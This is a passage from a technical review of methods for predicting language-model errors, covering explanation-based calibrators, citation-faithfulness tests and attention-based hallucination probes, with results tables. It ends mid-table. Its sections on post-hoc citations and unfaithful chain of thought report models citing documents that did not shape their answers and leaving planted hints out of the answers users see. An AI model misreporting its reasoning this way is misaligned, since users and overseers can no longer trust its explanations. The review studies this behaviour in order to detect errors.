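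The largest gain came on a synthetic task, where explanations were easiest to check. Each passage consists of sentences such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and the question is who hangs out with a student. Every explanation restates two such sentences, so a program can test for an exact match. Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers in order and kept the first with a matching explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. This gives some indication of how much is lost by using the looser word count on real text.

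### The same formula for search agents

Models have improved enormously since InstructGPT, but the formula is still in use. Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, apply it to search agents, which are language models that issue queries, read the results and repeat before answering. They ran each agent eight times per question and let the attempts vote, weighting each vote by

w = max over documents d of |answer text ∩ d| / |answer text|

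The only real change is that Kook and colleagues score the answer text as a whole instead of taking its worst sentence. Across five models and four benchmarks, this weighting matched or beat both a plain majority vote and DeepConf, a method that weights votes by token probabilities. It beat DeepConf by at most 5.4 points. For one agent on one benchmark, they also measured how well each score separates right attempts from wrong ones, and found an AUROC of 0.908 for overlap and 0.837 for DeepConf.

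Token probabilities do badly here because words copied from a document in the model's context get a high probability, whether or not they were the right words to copy. The problem is similar to that of the planted sentences in adversarial SQuAD. Copied tokens had a log-probability 0.50 higher on average than the others, which makes them about 1.6 times as probable. The median attempt copied 93% of its content words. On questions that all eight attempts got wrong, the average DeepConf score was still 87% of its peak.

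Overlap differed between right and wrong attempts mainly on names and numbers. The gap was 0.145 for tokens with digits, 0.092 for capitalised names and 0.010 for common words. In the Yemchuk example, counting only names and other capitalised words would lower the false explanation's score to 0.67 and raise the true one's to 1.00, a much wider margin than before. The true paraphrase would still score low, because "Ukraine" doesn't match "Ukrainian".

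The overlap score reflects how closely an answer resembles documents about the question, even ones that the attempt never read. When Kook and colleagues paired each attempt's answer with the documents that another attempt at the same question had retrieved, the gap in the score between right and wrong answers stayed at 0.080. With documents from a different question, it fell to 0.025. The score is a good proxy for a successful search. Right attempts had found 94% of the documents known to hold the evidence, and wrong ones 31%.

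The failures resemble the Atzerodt case. Of 616 questions that at least one attempt got right, the vote picked a wrong answer for 26. In 24 of those, the winning attempt had found documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The advantage over DeepConf disappeared when the agents had to answer with a single name, because there was hardly any text left to match.

*SIEVES* (2026) trains a scorer to judge whether a model pointed to the relevant part of a picture and whether its answer fits that part. Adding these judgements to an ordinary correctness score helped in choosing which answers to withhold on unfamiliar data.

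### Clues in the wording

A calibrator can also ignore the passage and use only the wording of the model's explanation. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 label teachers' remarks in classroom transcripts and briefly justify each label. A random forest that received only word counts from the justification predicted whether the label was right with an F1 of 0.83. Faulty justifications were five times as likely to contain hedges such as "might", while correct ones contained more words such as "because". For most labels, shorter justifications were more reliable.

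This is encouraging, but the task is labelling and the test has a weakness. The 30,300 justifications covered about 10,500 remarks, and the description of the random split doesn't mention keeping justifications for the same remark together. The forest could therefore have been trained on one model's justification and tested on another model's justification for the same remark.

Results for question answering are much less consistent. *CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained logistic regressions on surface features of the reasoning that three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters wrote before answering multiple-choice questions. The AUROC was 0.67 to 0.82 on mathematics, 0.54 to 0.59 on medical exams, and 0.50 to 0.61 on elementary science. Mathematical reasoning includes its intermediate results in the text. A medical answer is more likely to fail because a fact is missing or wrong,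 and a sentence stating a wrong fact may read just like a correct one.

A stronger reader doesn't necessarily solve this. Xiong and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 70B rate how well each explanation supported the chosen answer, without showing it the correct one. On the medical questions, Ministral 3 8B's explanations averaged 94.9 out of 100, although 35% of its answers were wrong. The explanations of wrong answers must therefore have averaged at least 85, even if every explanation of a right answer scored 100. The order of the ratings might still help separate right answers from wrong ones, but a person reading the explanations would find most of those for wrong answers convincing.

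Hedging also does little to help predict whether an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models that weren't asked how sure they were hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Ranking answers by whether they contained hedging gave an AUROC of 0.56.

### Citations added after the fact

Many systems now attach a citation to each statement, which seems to explain where the statement came from. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* that the document should also have had a causal effect on the statement. A model may have learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, give that answer from memory, and then cite a document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the document had no effect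 on the answer.

They tested for this in Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The steps were:

1. Have the model answer a question from five retrieved documents.
2. Take a short phrase for which it cited a source, typically about four tokens long.
3. Append the phrase to a document that the model had not cited for it, where it makes no sense.
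4. Ask again and see whether the model now cites the doctored document for that phrase.

When the doctored document was one that the model had judged relevant but not cited, it gained a citation in 273 of 476 cases, or 57%. For documents on unrelated subjects, the figure was 12%. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, so it doesn't directly measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, though Wallat and colleagues describe it as "up to 57% of citations" lacking faithfulness. It also covers only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer. Of all 702 plantings, 39% attracted a citation.

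Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, and found lower rates. They counted every planting and compared each result with a run in which they planted nothing. The citation moved to the passage containing the planted phrase in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, between 9% and 15% on two other datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on questions about web text. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about the actor. After Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

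The two studies differ in the number of citations as well as in the model. Command-R+ cited about three documents per statement, so a doctored document could be added to the list, as in Wallat and colleagues' own example. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so a doctored document had to replace the original. They also point out that the doctored document does contain the planted words, so a model told to answer from the documents may be right to cite it.

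The main aim of one study was to test whether training for correct answers makes citations more faithful. It compared a Qwen model with three search agents that other groups had trained from it, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None of the agents had detectably more faithful citations than the original model on any dataset, and one did worse on the web text.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They swapped internal activations between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one, to see which parts controlled the citation. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether the same name occurred in both the question and the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the decisive parts, which suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes.

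Neither planting study reports whether answers with easily moved citations are wrong more often, so they don't show whether this feature would help a calibrator. The Joker answer was right both times.

### Grounded in the passage, or the cause of the answer

Longer written reasoning can also support an answer without having produced it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls reasoning post-hoc when the model's answer is settled before the reasoning begins. One test is to replace the reasoning with dots or a misleading argument. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably didn't determine it.

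Other tests plant a hint in the prompt. In an experiment described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), researchers included an answer in the prompt and asked the model to justify its choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In *Lie to Me* (2026), twelve reasoning models mentioned hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. These figures come from keyword matching, which may count mentions that don't admit the hint had any influence. Even so, a calibrator that reads only the visible explanation would miss most of the evidence that a hint was involved. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models answered "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is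 greater than X, and gave reasoning for each answer.

An unfaithful explanation, like an unfaithful attribution score, may still help to predict errors. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how much an answer depended on reasoning steps other than those that should support it. Answers with more of this dependence were more uncertain on every dataset and model, but the dependence was not consistently linked to whether the answer was right.

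The 2022 experiments support the same conclusion. When InstructGPT answered before explaining, the explanation could not have influenced the answer. Yet on the synthetic task, whether the explanation was factual matched whether the answer was correct 89.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% when the explanation came first. On adversarial HotpotQA, the overlap calibrator raised AUC by 4.2 points when the explanation came after the answer and by 4.4 points when it came before.

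A likely reason is that a model explaining an answer it has already given still has to find support for it. If the answer is right, the model can copy the facts that establish it. If the answer is wrong, the passage usually contains no such facts, and the model has to alter a fact, as it did with Yemchuk's nationality. The check then tests whether support exists, regardless of what produced the answer.

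By the same reasoning, the check should fail in two cases. If a passage states a falsehood outright, it gives the model good support for a wrong answer. Kook and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned documents would raise the score of any attempt that copied them. If the model gives a right answer from memory and the passage doesn't contain it, the explanation has nothing to match, and the system would withhold a correct answer.

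## Attention patterns as error signals in large language models

The calibrators built for extractive models start from the probability of one span. A large language model writes its answer token by token, and a fluent wrong answer can get a high probability at every step. These models also have far more attention to examine. Even the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 has 672 attention heads. Researchers now compute a few numbers per head that describe the shape of its attention, pool them over the answer, and train a small classifier to predict whether the answer is correct. The features for extractive models recorded which kinds of word had influenced the answer, whereas these numbers mostly ignore what the words are. Papers in this area call the classifier a probe and call a wrong or unsupported answer a hallucination.

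The invented weights below, for one head and four tokens, illustrate several of the features. Each row shows how a token divides its attention. In a model that generates text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

| Attending token | Start marker | Halden | opened | 1871 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1 | – | – | – |
| Halden | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| opened | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
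| 1871 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

### Divergence from uniform attention

One simple feature measures how far a head's attention is from an even spread. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For attention weights P over T tokens, the divergence from the uniform distribution U is

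D(P ‖ U) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / (1/T)] = log T − H(P)

where H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) is the entropy, which is high when attention is spread out. In the last row of the example, the entropy is 1.09 and log 4 is 1.39, so the divergence is 0.30. Perfectly even attention would score 0, and attention to a single token would score 1.39.

The method averages this number over the generated tokens to get one feature per head. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the answer is correct as σ(w · x + b), where x is the list of features, w the learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adds a lasso penalty, λ Σ |wⱼ|, which sets many weights to exactly zero, so the classifier uses only some of the heads.

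The table gives the AUROC for three models. An answer to TriviaQA or HotpotQA must match a reference string to count as correct. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is used in its multiple-choice form, so the model must pick the right letter. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the final number must be right.

| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
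| TruthfulQA | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

The reported TriviaQA accuracy and calibration error are also identical for Llama and Mistral, so one row may be a copying mistake.

The paper does not compute a probability baseline on the same answers as these scores. For HotpotQA with Mistral, it takes its baselines from earlier work: 0.55 for perplexity, which summarises the token probabilities; 0.62 for the maximum entropy of the output; and 0.70 for semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers. The lead of 0.16 over output entropy is large, but differences in prompts or grading could explain some of it. A comparison on TruthfulQA is weaker still, because the earlier scores are for written answers and the new ones are for multiple choice.

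Another concern is that the divergence partly measures length. If the context doubles from four tokens to eight and the new tokens get no attention, the entropy stays at 1.09 but log T rises, so the divergence goes from 0.30 to 0.99. Length also predicts errors. On TriviaQA with Llama, answer length had an AUROC of 0.36 for predicting a correct answer, so predicting that shorter answers are right would score 0.64. That is far below 0.835, and van Dijk treats it as close to chance in a list of sanity checks, but no test gives the probe length as a competing input.

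Attention within the prompt, before the model wrote anything, gave an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.871 for the answer tokens. Some of the signal therefore concerns the question, as with the input-property features of older calibrators. The paper's evidence that the signal is concentrated on named entities is weak. They made up 73% of the 1% of words with the most extreme divergence, but that 1% is only about 15 words, and named entities made up 67% of all 1,445 words in the sample.

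The paper does not test the probe on a dataset it was not trained on, and leaves this to future work. No head was regularly selected on all four datasets, which is discouraging for transfer. Many heads carry overlapping information, though, since removing the 50 most heavily weighted ones raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872.

### Attention sinks

Some tokens collect a disproportionate share of attention although they carry little meaning. These attention sinks are typically the start marker, spaces and punctuation. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, turned them into a detector called SinkProbe:

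1. For each head, compute every token's sink score, the average attention it gets from itself and all later tokens.
2. Sort the scores and keep the k largest.
3. Join these lists across all heads and layers.
4. Train a logistic regression on the result.

With positions numbered from 0, the sink score of token i in a text of T tokens is

sᵢ = [1 / (T − i)] × Σ Aᵤᵢ, for u = i to T − 1

where Aᵤᵢ is the attention that token u pays to token i. In the example, the start marker scores (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.725 and "Halden" scores (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.267. Sorting discards the identity and position of the tokens, so the classifier sees only how strongly attention piles up.

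Binkowski and colleagues use sinks to explain why several earlier attention features worked. The relation is exact for one of them. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) treats attention as a graph and uses the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the graph is connected. Because tokens attend only backwards, the matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are simply its diagonal entries, which equal

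lᵢ = sᵢ − Aᵢᵢ

A token's eigenvalue is its sink score minus its attention to itself. The subtraction matters most for the start marker, which is usually the largest sink. The start marker can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is 1 and its eigenvalue can't be positive. In the example, its eigenvalue is −0.275, while that of "Halden" is 0.067. The older feature therefore ranks the largest sink lower, which may partly explain why SinkProbe usually does a little better.

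For the other features the link is looser:

- LLM-Check averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself. Attention that goes to a sink leaves less for the token itself and lowers the score.
- Lookback Lens compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer written so far. A sink within the answer shifts the ratio towards the answer.
- MTopDiv, the measure behind a detector called TOHA, treats strong attention as a short distance and adds up the distances in the cheapest tree that connects the answer to the prompt. Sinks supply many of the short links.

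These arguments show that sinks influence the older scores, but not that sinks are the part of those scores that predicts errors. It is also unclear why sinks would accompany errors. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that the model stops using information from across the input and relies instead on expectations learned in training. In support, they find that the probe tends to rely on the layers where the size of the attention output differs most between right and wrong answers. They describe this evidence as correlational and have not tested whether suppressing sinks reduces errors.

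SinkProbe was tested on four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, five of general questions and two of mathematics. GPT-4.1 labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference, except on GSM8K, where a program checked the number. SinkProbe's AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.896, and it was the best of seven attention methods in 23 of the 28 model-dataset combinations. In 20 of those 23, its relative lead over the runner-up was under 1.5%, often less than the standard deviation across the five test folds. Its reported score is also the best from nine values of k, and some rivals had no such setting to choose. The safer conclusion is that several attention features work about equally well.

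All the rivals were attention methods. The experiment includes no probability baseline, no classifier on other internal signals and no test on unfamiliar data.

### Attention as a graph

SinkProbe and the other per-head statistics discard the connections between tokens. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) presents CHARM, a method that keeps them. CHARM makes each token a node and draws an edge from one token to another if any head gives the pair a weight above 0.05. Each edge holds the weights from all heads. Each node holds the token's attention to itself and, in one version, its activations (the vector of numbers that represents the token at a given layer).

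A graph neural network then updates each node from its neighbours. In the version they used, with hᵢ for the current description of token i, one round is

hᵢ ← up(hᵢ, average over neighbours j of msg(hⱼ, xᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ))

Here xᵢⱼ holds the attention weights on the edge, pᵢⱼ marks whether token j belongs to the prompt or the answer, and up and msg are small trained networks. After one to three rounds, a final layer scores each token, or averages the tokens and scores the whole answer. Frasca and colleagues prove that one round can approximate Lookback Lens as closely as desired. The message network keeps attention to the prompt and attention to the answer in separate slots, and the update network computes their ratio.

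Two tasks use Llama 2 7B and include a source text: document questions (NQ) and news summaries (CNN). In both, the classifier has to find the tokens in annotated unsupported passages. Three tasks use Mistral 7B and have one label per answer, mostly from string matching: film facts, pronouns in sentences that invite gender stereotypes (WinoBias), and arithmetic. The table gives AUROC. The activation probe is a logistic regression, with results shown for the best of three layers.

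| Dataset | Token probabilities | Activation probe | CHARM, attention only | CHARM, attention and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.498 | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| CNN | 0.544 | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Movies | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| WinoBias | 0.645 | 0.766 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Math | 0.545 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

Attention outperforms token probabilities by more than 0.2 on four of the five datasets. Its advantage over the activation probe is much smaller, and the probe does better on WinoBias and arithmetic.

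The graph helps most when the model works from a text. Removing the edges lowered AUROC from 0.754 to 0.708 on CNN, but only from 0.817 to 0.806 on arithmetic (using activations from a later layer than in the table). On film facts, a fixed average over neighbouring tokens already reached 0.786 without trained message passing.

### Attention dispersion

More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, look at how much attention differs from layer to layer. At each step t they compute the entropy of every head and average it over the heads of layer l to get Eₗ. The dispersion is the standard deviation of these averages over the L layers:

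dispersion(t) = √[(1/L) × Σ (Eₗ − Ē)²]

where Ē is the mean over layers. If three layers have entropies of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the dispersion is 0.41; if all three are 1.0, it is zero. More and Pawar call this temporal dispersion and describe it as a sign of unstable reasoning, but the formula compares layers at a single moment. Averaging it over the answer doesn't measure change over time either.

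The paper presents the metric as usable without training, but the results come from a logistic regression that combines the average dispersion with the mean and maximum attention entropy and an attention-based confidence score. The baseline is a logistic regression on the mean and maximum entropy of the output distribution and a score based on output probability. The base models are two small versions of Qwen2.5, and an answer counts as wrong if its final result doesn't match the reference. MATH-500 consists of competition problems.

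| Test | Output features | Attention features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.690 | 0.699 | 0.009 |
| MATH-500, 1.5 billion | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| MATH-500, 3 billion | 0.582 | 0.658 | 0.076 |

The gain is largest where the baseline is barely above chance, and even there the attention features rank answers poorly. The 95% interval for that gain, 0.057 to 0.095, comes from many splits of the same 254 problems, so it probably understates how much the result would vary on new problems. More and Pawar don't report how the dispersion does alone, so the two plain entropy features could account for the whole gain. Both of their datasets are mathematics, and they didn't train on one and test on the other. They also didn't test an activation probe.

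### Attention against hidden states

Anyone who can read a model's attention weights can also read its hidden states, the activations at each layer, which a forward pass computes anyway. Attention features are therefore worth extracting only if they improve error prediction over hidden states alone.

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. They gave a Qwen3 model a source text, a question and an existing answer, usually written by another model, and trained logistic regressions to detect answers that the text doesn't support. The table gives AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The sink features follow SinkProbe. Volodichev and colleagues compressed both these and the hidden states to 64 numbers.

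| Input to the classifier | RAGTruth QA | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's token probabilities | 0.765 | 0.680 | 0.703 |
| Hidden states | 0.862 | 0.846 | 0.804 |
| Attention sinks | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.803 |
| Sinks and hidden states | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.824 |

This supplies two of the comparisons missing from the SinkProbe paper. Sinks beat probabilities by 0.10 to 0.20, although the probabilities came from the reader model and not from the model that wrote the answer. Sinks beat hidden states in 8 of 12 combinations of dataset and reader size, but their average lead over all 12 was less than 0.01. Adding sinks to hidden states raised the AUROC in all 12, by 0.016 on average, but the gain in F1 was statistically significant in only two.

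Even that small advantage might shrink with a stronger hidden-state probe, because the sink features come from every layer while the hidden states come from one middle layer, chosen without tuning. Hidden states slightly outperformed attention divergence on TriviaQA (0.850 against 0.835), though this comparison also relies on a borrowed figure.

Some published hidden-state scores are much higher. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports 0.90 to 1.00 on four datasets for probes on single layers. An untrained score, the average entropy of the last token's attention, reached 0.87 to 0.94 on HaluEval, where the model sees the evidence, and 0.49 to 0.77 elsewhere. But the benchmarks supplied the right and wrong answers, so a probe could learn how the wrong ones are usually worded. Volodichev and colleagues found this problem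 in HaluBench, where a classifier that saw only the words of the answer reached 0.84 before they filtered the data.

### Tests on unfamiliar data

Of the four methods, only CHARM has a published test on a dataset its classifier was not trained on, and that test covers one pair of datasets. The table compares CHARM's AUROC when the classifier is trained and tested on the same dataset with its AUROC when it is trained on the other one.

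| Classifier | CNN, trained on CNN | CNN, trained on NQ | NQ, trained on NQ | NQ, trained on CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM, attention | 0.754 | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.655 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.744 | 0.686 | 0.719 | 0.620 |
| Activation probe, layer 24 | 0.713 | 0.634 | 0.730 | 0.638 |

CHARM loses about 0.1 in each direction, and its lead over the other classifiers disappears on the summaries. The shift is fairly mild, since both datasets use the same base model and concern claims that a source text doesn't support.

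The closest evidence on SinkProbe is a test of the Laplacian eigenvalues, which are sink scores with self-attention removed. Their AUROC fell about as much as that of other attention features when the training and test data came from different question answering datasets. It was still the highest in every case except on TruthfulQA, where all the methods transferred poorly.

Volodichev and colleagues tested how well five published attention detectors transfer between the six sources in HaluBench, with Qwen3 8B as the reader. The detectors ranged from one that needs no labels to several that use about 150 labels to choose a layer or a few heads. A simplified Lookback Lens did worst. When fitted on RAGTruth, it scored 0.88 there but averaged 0.55 on the other five sources. Averaged over all six choices of fitting source, it scored 0.51 on unfamiliar data, which is about chance.

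Detectors with fewer settings to fit were steadier across sources. INTRYGUE, which fits only the number of heads to use, lost at most 0.01 on average when applied to other sources. But whichever source it was fitted on, it scored about 0.40 on DROP, a dataset of questions that involve arithmetic over a passage, which means its signal pointed the wrong way there. No detector exceeded 0.53 on questions about financial filings. With around 150 test examples per source, each score is uncertain by about 0.09 either way, but the failures on these two sources recur throughout the results. The comparison did not include SinkProbe's full classifier.

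Classifiers trained on attention graphs also transferred weakly between datasets in diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer over several steps. *TDGNet* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.55 for a classifier trained on mathematics and tested on TriviaQA, and 0.59 to 0.62 for one trained on HotpotQA and tested on other datasets.

Hidden-state probes also do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. In *TriLens* (2026), one probe averaged 0.778 on its training datasets and 0.678 on others, while the paper's own method fell only from 0.907 to 0.848. That method takes its features from the entropy of the word predictions read off at each layer, which makes output-style probabilities from inside the model a serious competitor to attention. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), hidden-state probes trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluEval scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64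 to 0.70 on summaries, though their training data included summaries.

### Access to the model's internals

All four methods need the attention weights of every head but no gradients, and CHARM's second version also needs activations. Open-weight models provide this access. According to More and Pawar (September 2026), proprietary services such as GPT-4 and Claude give users only the final text or restricted output logits, the raw scores behind token probabilities. Users therefore can't compute attention features for these models, and sometimes can't compute a full probability baseline either.

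Even with access to the model, attention features can take a lot of memory or time to compute. Fast implementations of attention never store the full table of weights, which takes about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens for a layer with 32 heads. Volodichev and colleagues compute the statistics for five published detectors without storing the table, which adds 16% to the time of a forward pass through Qwen3 8B at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. A trained classifier is also tied to its base model, since another model may have a different number of heads and layers.

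An open model can check a closed model's answers by reading them, as in Volodichev and colleagues' experiment. Their smallest reader, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.866 on RAGTruth with sink features, close to the 8-billion-parameter reader's 0.880, but the gap was wider on HaluBench (0.801 against 0.877). The approach needs labelled examples and a source text, and prompting a model to judge the answers sometimes works better. Qwen3.5 9B, prompted this way, scored 0.909 on RAGTruth, higher than any of the trained classifiers, but the best classifiers beat its scores of 0.859 and 0.786 on the other two datasets.

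The reader's attention reflects how the reader processes a finished answer, so it carries no information about how the closed model produced it.

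## Measuring whether an answer came from the passage or from memory

A language model given retrieved text can take a fact from that text or from what it learned in training. Ye and Durrett summed attribution over the passage, which was an early but slow way to measure how much each source contributed to an answer. Newer methods estimate this from the model's internals in one pass. Most are meant to find statements that the text doesn't support, so they assume that the text is correct and relevant.

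These measures use the two parts of a transformer layer, attention and the feed-forward layer. Information from the passage can reach the answer only through attention. The feed-forward layer then transforms each token's vector separately, and earlier research suggests that it stores much of what the model learned in training. Both parts add their output to a running total for the token, called the residual stream. The measures therefore treat what attention adds as a proxy for the passage and what the feed-forward layers add as a proxy for memory. The separation is imperfect because a feed-forward layer also processes the information that attention has just added.

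### A ratio of attention weights

The simplest measure uses attention alone. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compute for each head, at each answer token,

ratio = A(context) / [A(context) + A(answer)]

where A(context) is the average weight per token of the supplied text and A(answer) the average weight per answer token written so far. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on 160 context tokens and 0.2 on 10 answer tokens, the averages are 0.005 and 0.02, and the ratio is 0.2. With the same split and 40 answer tokens the ratio would be 0.5, so the measure drifts as the answer grows.

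A logistic regression takes each head's average ratio over a span of the answer, which gives 1,024 inputs for Llama 2 7B. Chuang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to Natural Questions, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported parts. Its AUROC was 0.912 on the questions and 0.888 on the summaries, compared with 0.914 and 0.833 for a probe on the hidden states of layer 28.

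### The feed-forward layers as memory

A ratio of attention weights contains nothing about memory. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, added a second measurement. Their score for an answer takes four steps:

1. For each attention head, find the 10% of passage tokens that it attends to most, and average their final-layer vectors.
2. Take the cosine similarity between this average and the answer token's own final-layer vector. This is the context score E.
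3. For each feed-forward layer, convert the residual stream before and after the layer into probabilities over the vocabulary, as if each were the model's final output. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ, is the memory score P.
4. Average both scores over the answer and combine them as α ΣP − β ΣE, over the layers and heads that best predict unsupported answers in labelled data. A high result means that the answer is probably unsupported.

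In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average context score on supported answers than on unsupported ones, and the later feed-forward layers had higher memory scores on the unsupported ones. Sun and colleagues also added noise to the attention of heads that copy text, and amplified the feed-forward layers they had linked to errors. Both changes hurt the model's predictions of truthful answers more than the same changes to other heads and layers. The researchers conclude that the model fails to attend to the right text less often than it finds that text but loses the information while writing the answer.

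The table gives AUROC for Llama 3 8B on two sets of labelled answers, RAGTruth and Dolly. The chunk version compares stretches of text instead of single tokens.

| Score | RAGTruth | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.624 | 0.592 |
| Output entropy | 0.702 | 0.601 |
| Best rival method | 0.709 | 0.704 |
| ReDeEP, by token | 0.752 | 0.670 |
| ReDeEP, by chunk | 0.729 | 0.735 |

Each version scores highest on one dataset, by 0.04 or less over the best competing method. The gain over the output probabilities alone is larger but uneven.

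### Dividing a token's probability among seven sources

*TPA*, whose part-of-speech averages came up earlier, treats the division between passage and memory as too coarse and splits each answer token's probability among seven sources: the question, the retrieved text, the earlier answer tokens, the current token, the feed-forward layers, the initial embedding, and the final normalisation, which rescales the vector just before output. The shares add up exactly to that probability.

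The method computes the answer token's probability from the residual stream after each component and attributes to each component the change it makes. In a hypothetical one-layer model, the probability of "1871" might be 0.01 after the initial embedding, 0.41 after attention, 0.51 after the feed-forward layer and 0.56 after the final normalisation. The contributions are then 0.01 for the initial embedding, 0.40 for attention, 0.10 for the feed-forward layer and 0.05 for the normalisation.

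Attention's 0.40 still has to be divided among the tokens it came from. Each head h gets the share

exp(zₕ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), over all heads j

where zₕ is the amount the head adds to the token's raw score. If one head adds 2 and another adds 0, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12, or 0.35 and 0.05 of the 0.40. Each head's credit then follows its attention weights. If the first head puts 0.8 of its attention on the passage and the second 0.1, the passage gets 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.29 of the final 0.56.

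This second step is much rougher than the first. The exponential is always positive, so when attention as a whole raises the probability, a head that lowered the token's score still gets positive credit. The passage therefore can't receive a negative share for making the answer less likely, an effect that a masking method such as LIME can show.

Averaging the seven numbers over each of 18 parts of speech gives 126 features. From these, an ensemble of boosted decision trees predicts whether the answer contains unsupported content. The table gives AUROC on RAGTruth. The ReDeEP figures come from the *TPA* comparison. Novo is a detector based on the size of attention heads' outputs.

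| Model | ReDeEP | Novo | TPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.746 | 0.761 | 0.787 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.824 | 0.851 | 0.868 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.729 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 0.842 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3 8B | – | 0.792 | 0.824 |

The comparison on Dolly mistakenly lists correlation coefficients from Sun and colleagues' table as AUROC values for ReDeEP and most other competing methods. With the correct figures, ReDeEP scores higher than TPA on Llama 2 7B (0.795 against 0.713) and Llama 2 13B (0.842 against 0.816), and TPA scores higher only on Llama 3 8B (0.761 against 0.735).

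Averaging the seven shares over all tokens, rather than separately for each part of speech, lowered F1 by 1.8 to 4.6% on RAGTruth. Computing the features takes about 20 seconds per answer on a data-centre GPU, using code that the researchers did not optimise for speed.

### Citations and the role of memory

Planted-phrase tests have shown that a model can cite a document that had no effect on its statement. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, try to detect a different failure from the model's internals, a citation to a document that doesn't support the statement. They had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents, with one numbered source per sentence, and computed four scores at the digit of each citation:

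- Context alignment: the cosine similarity between the citation token's final vector and an attention-weighted average of the document tokens' vectors.
- Sink use: the share of attention that goes to the first token of the input.
- Parametric force: the length of the vector that the feed-forward layer adds, √(Σ vₖ²).
- Pathway alignment: the cosine similarity between what attention adds and what the feed-forward layer adds.

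A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the citations and agreed substantially with human assessors (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). The smaller model had 93 unsupported citations out of 301, and the larger one had 107 out of 572. The table gives cross-validated AUROC, with no report's citations appearing in both the training and test data.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
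|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.638 | 0.670 |
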